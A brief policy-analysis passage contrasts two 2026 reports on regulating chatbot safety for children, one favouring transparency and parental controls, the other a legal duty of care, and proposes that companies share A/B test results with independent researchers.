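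Ambrose (2026) reports in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, opposes blanket bans and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care on chatbot companies. Such a duty could cover tuning for engagement without listing every forbidden feature, but a court would still have to decide whether the tuning had harmed anyone. Both approaches would work better if companies had to give independent researchers their A/B test results, along with the same users' answers about sleep, regret and whether they got what they came for.
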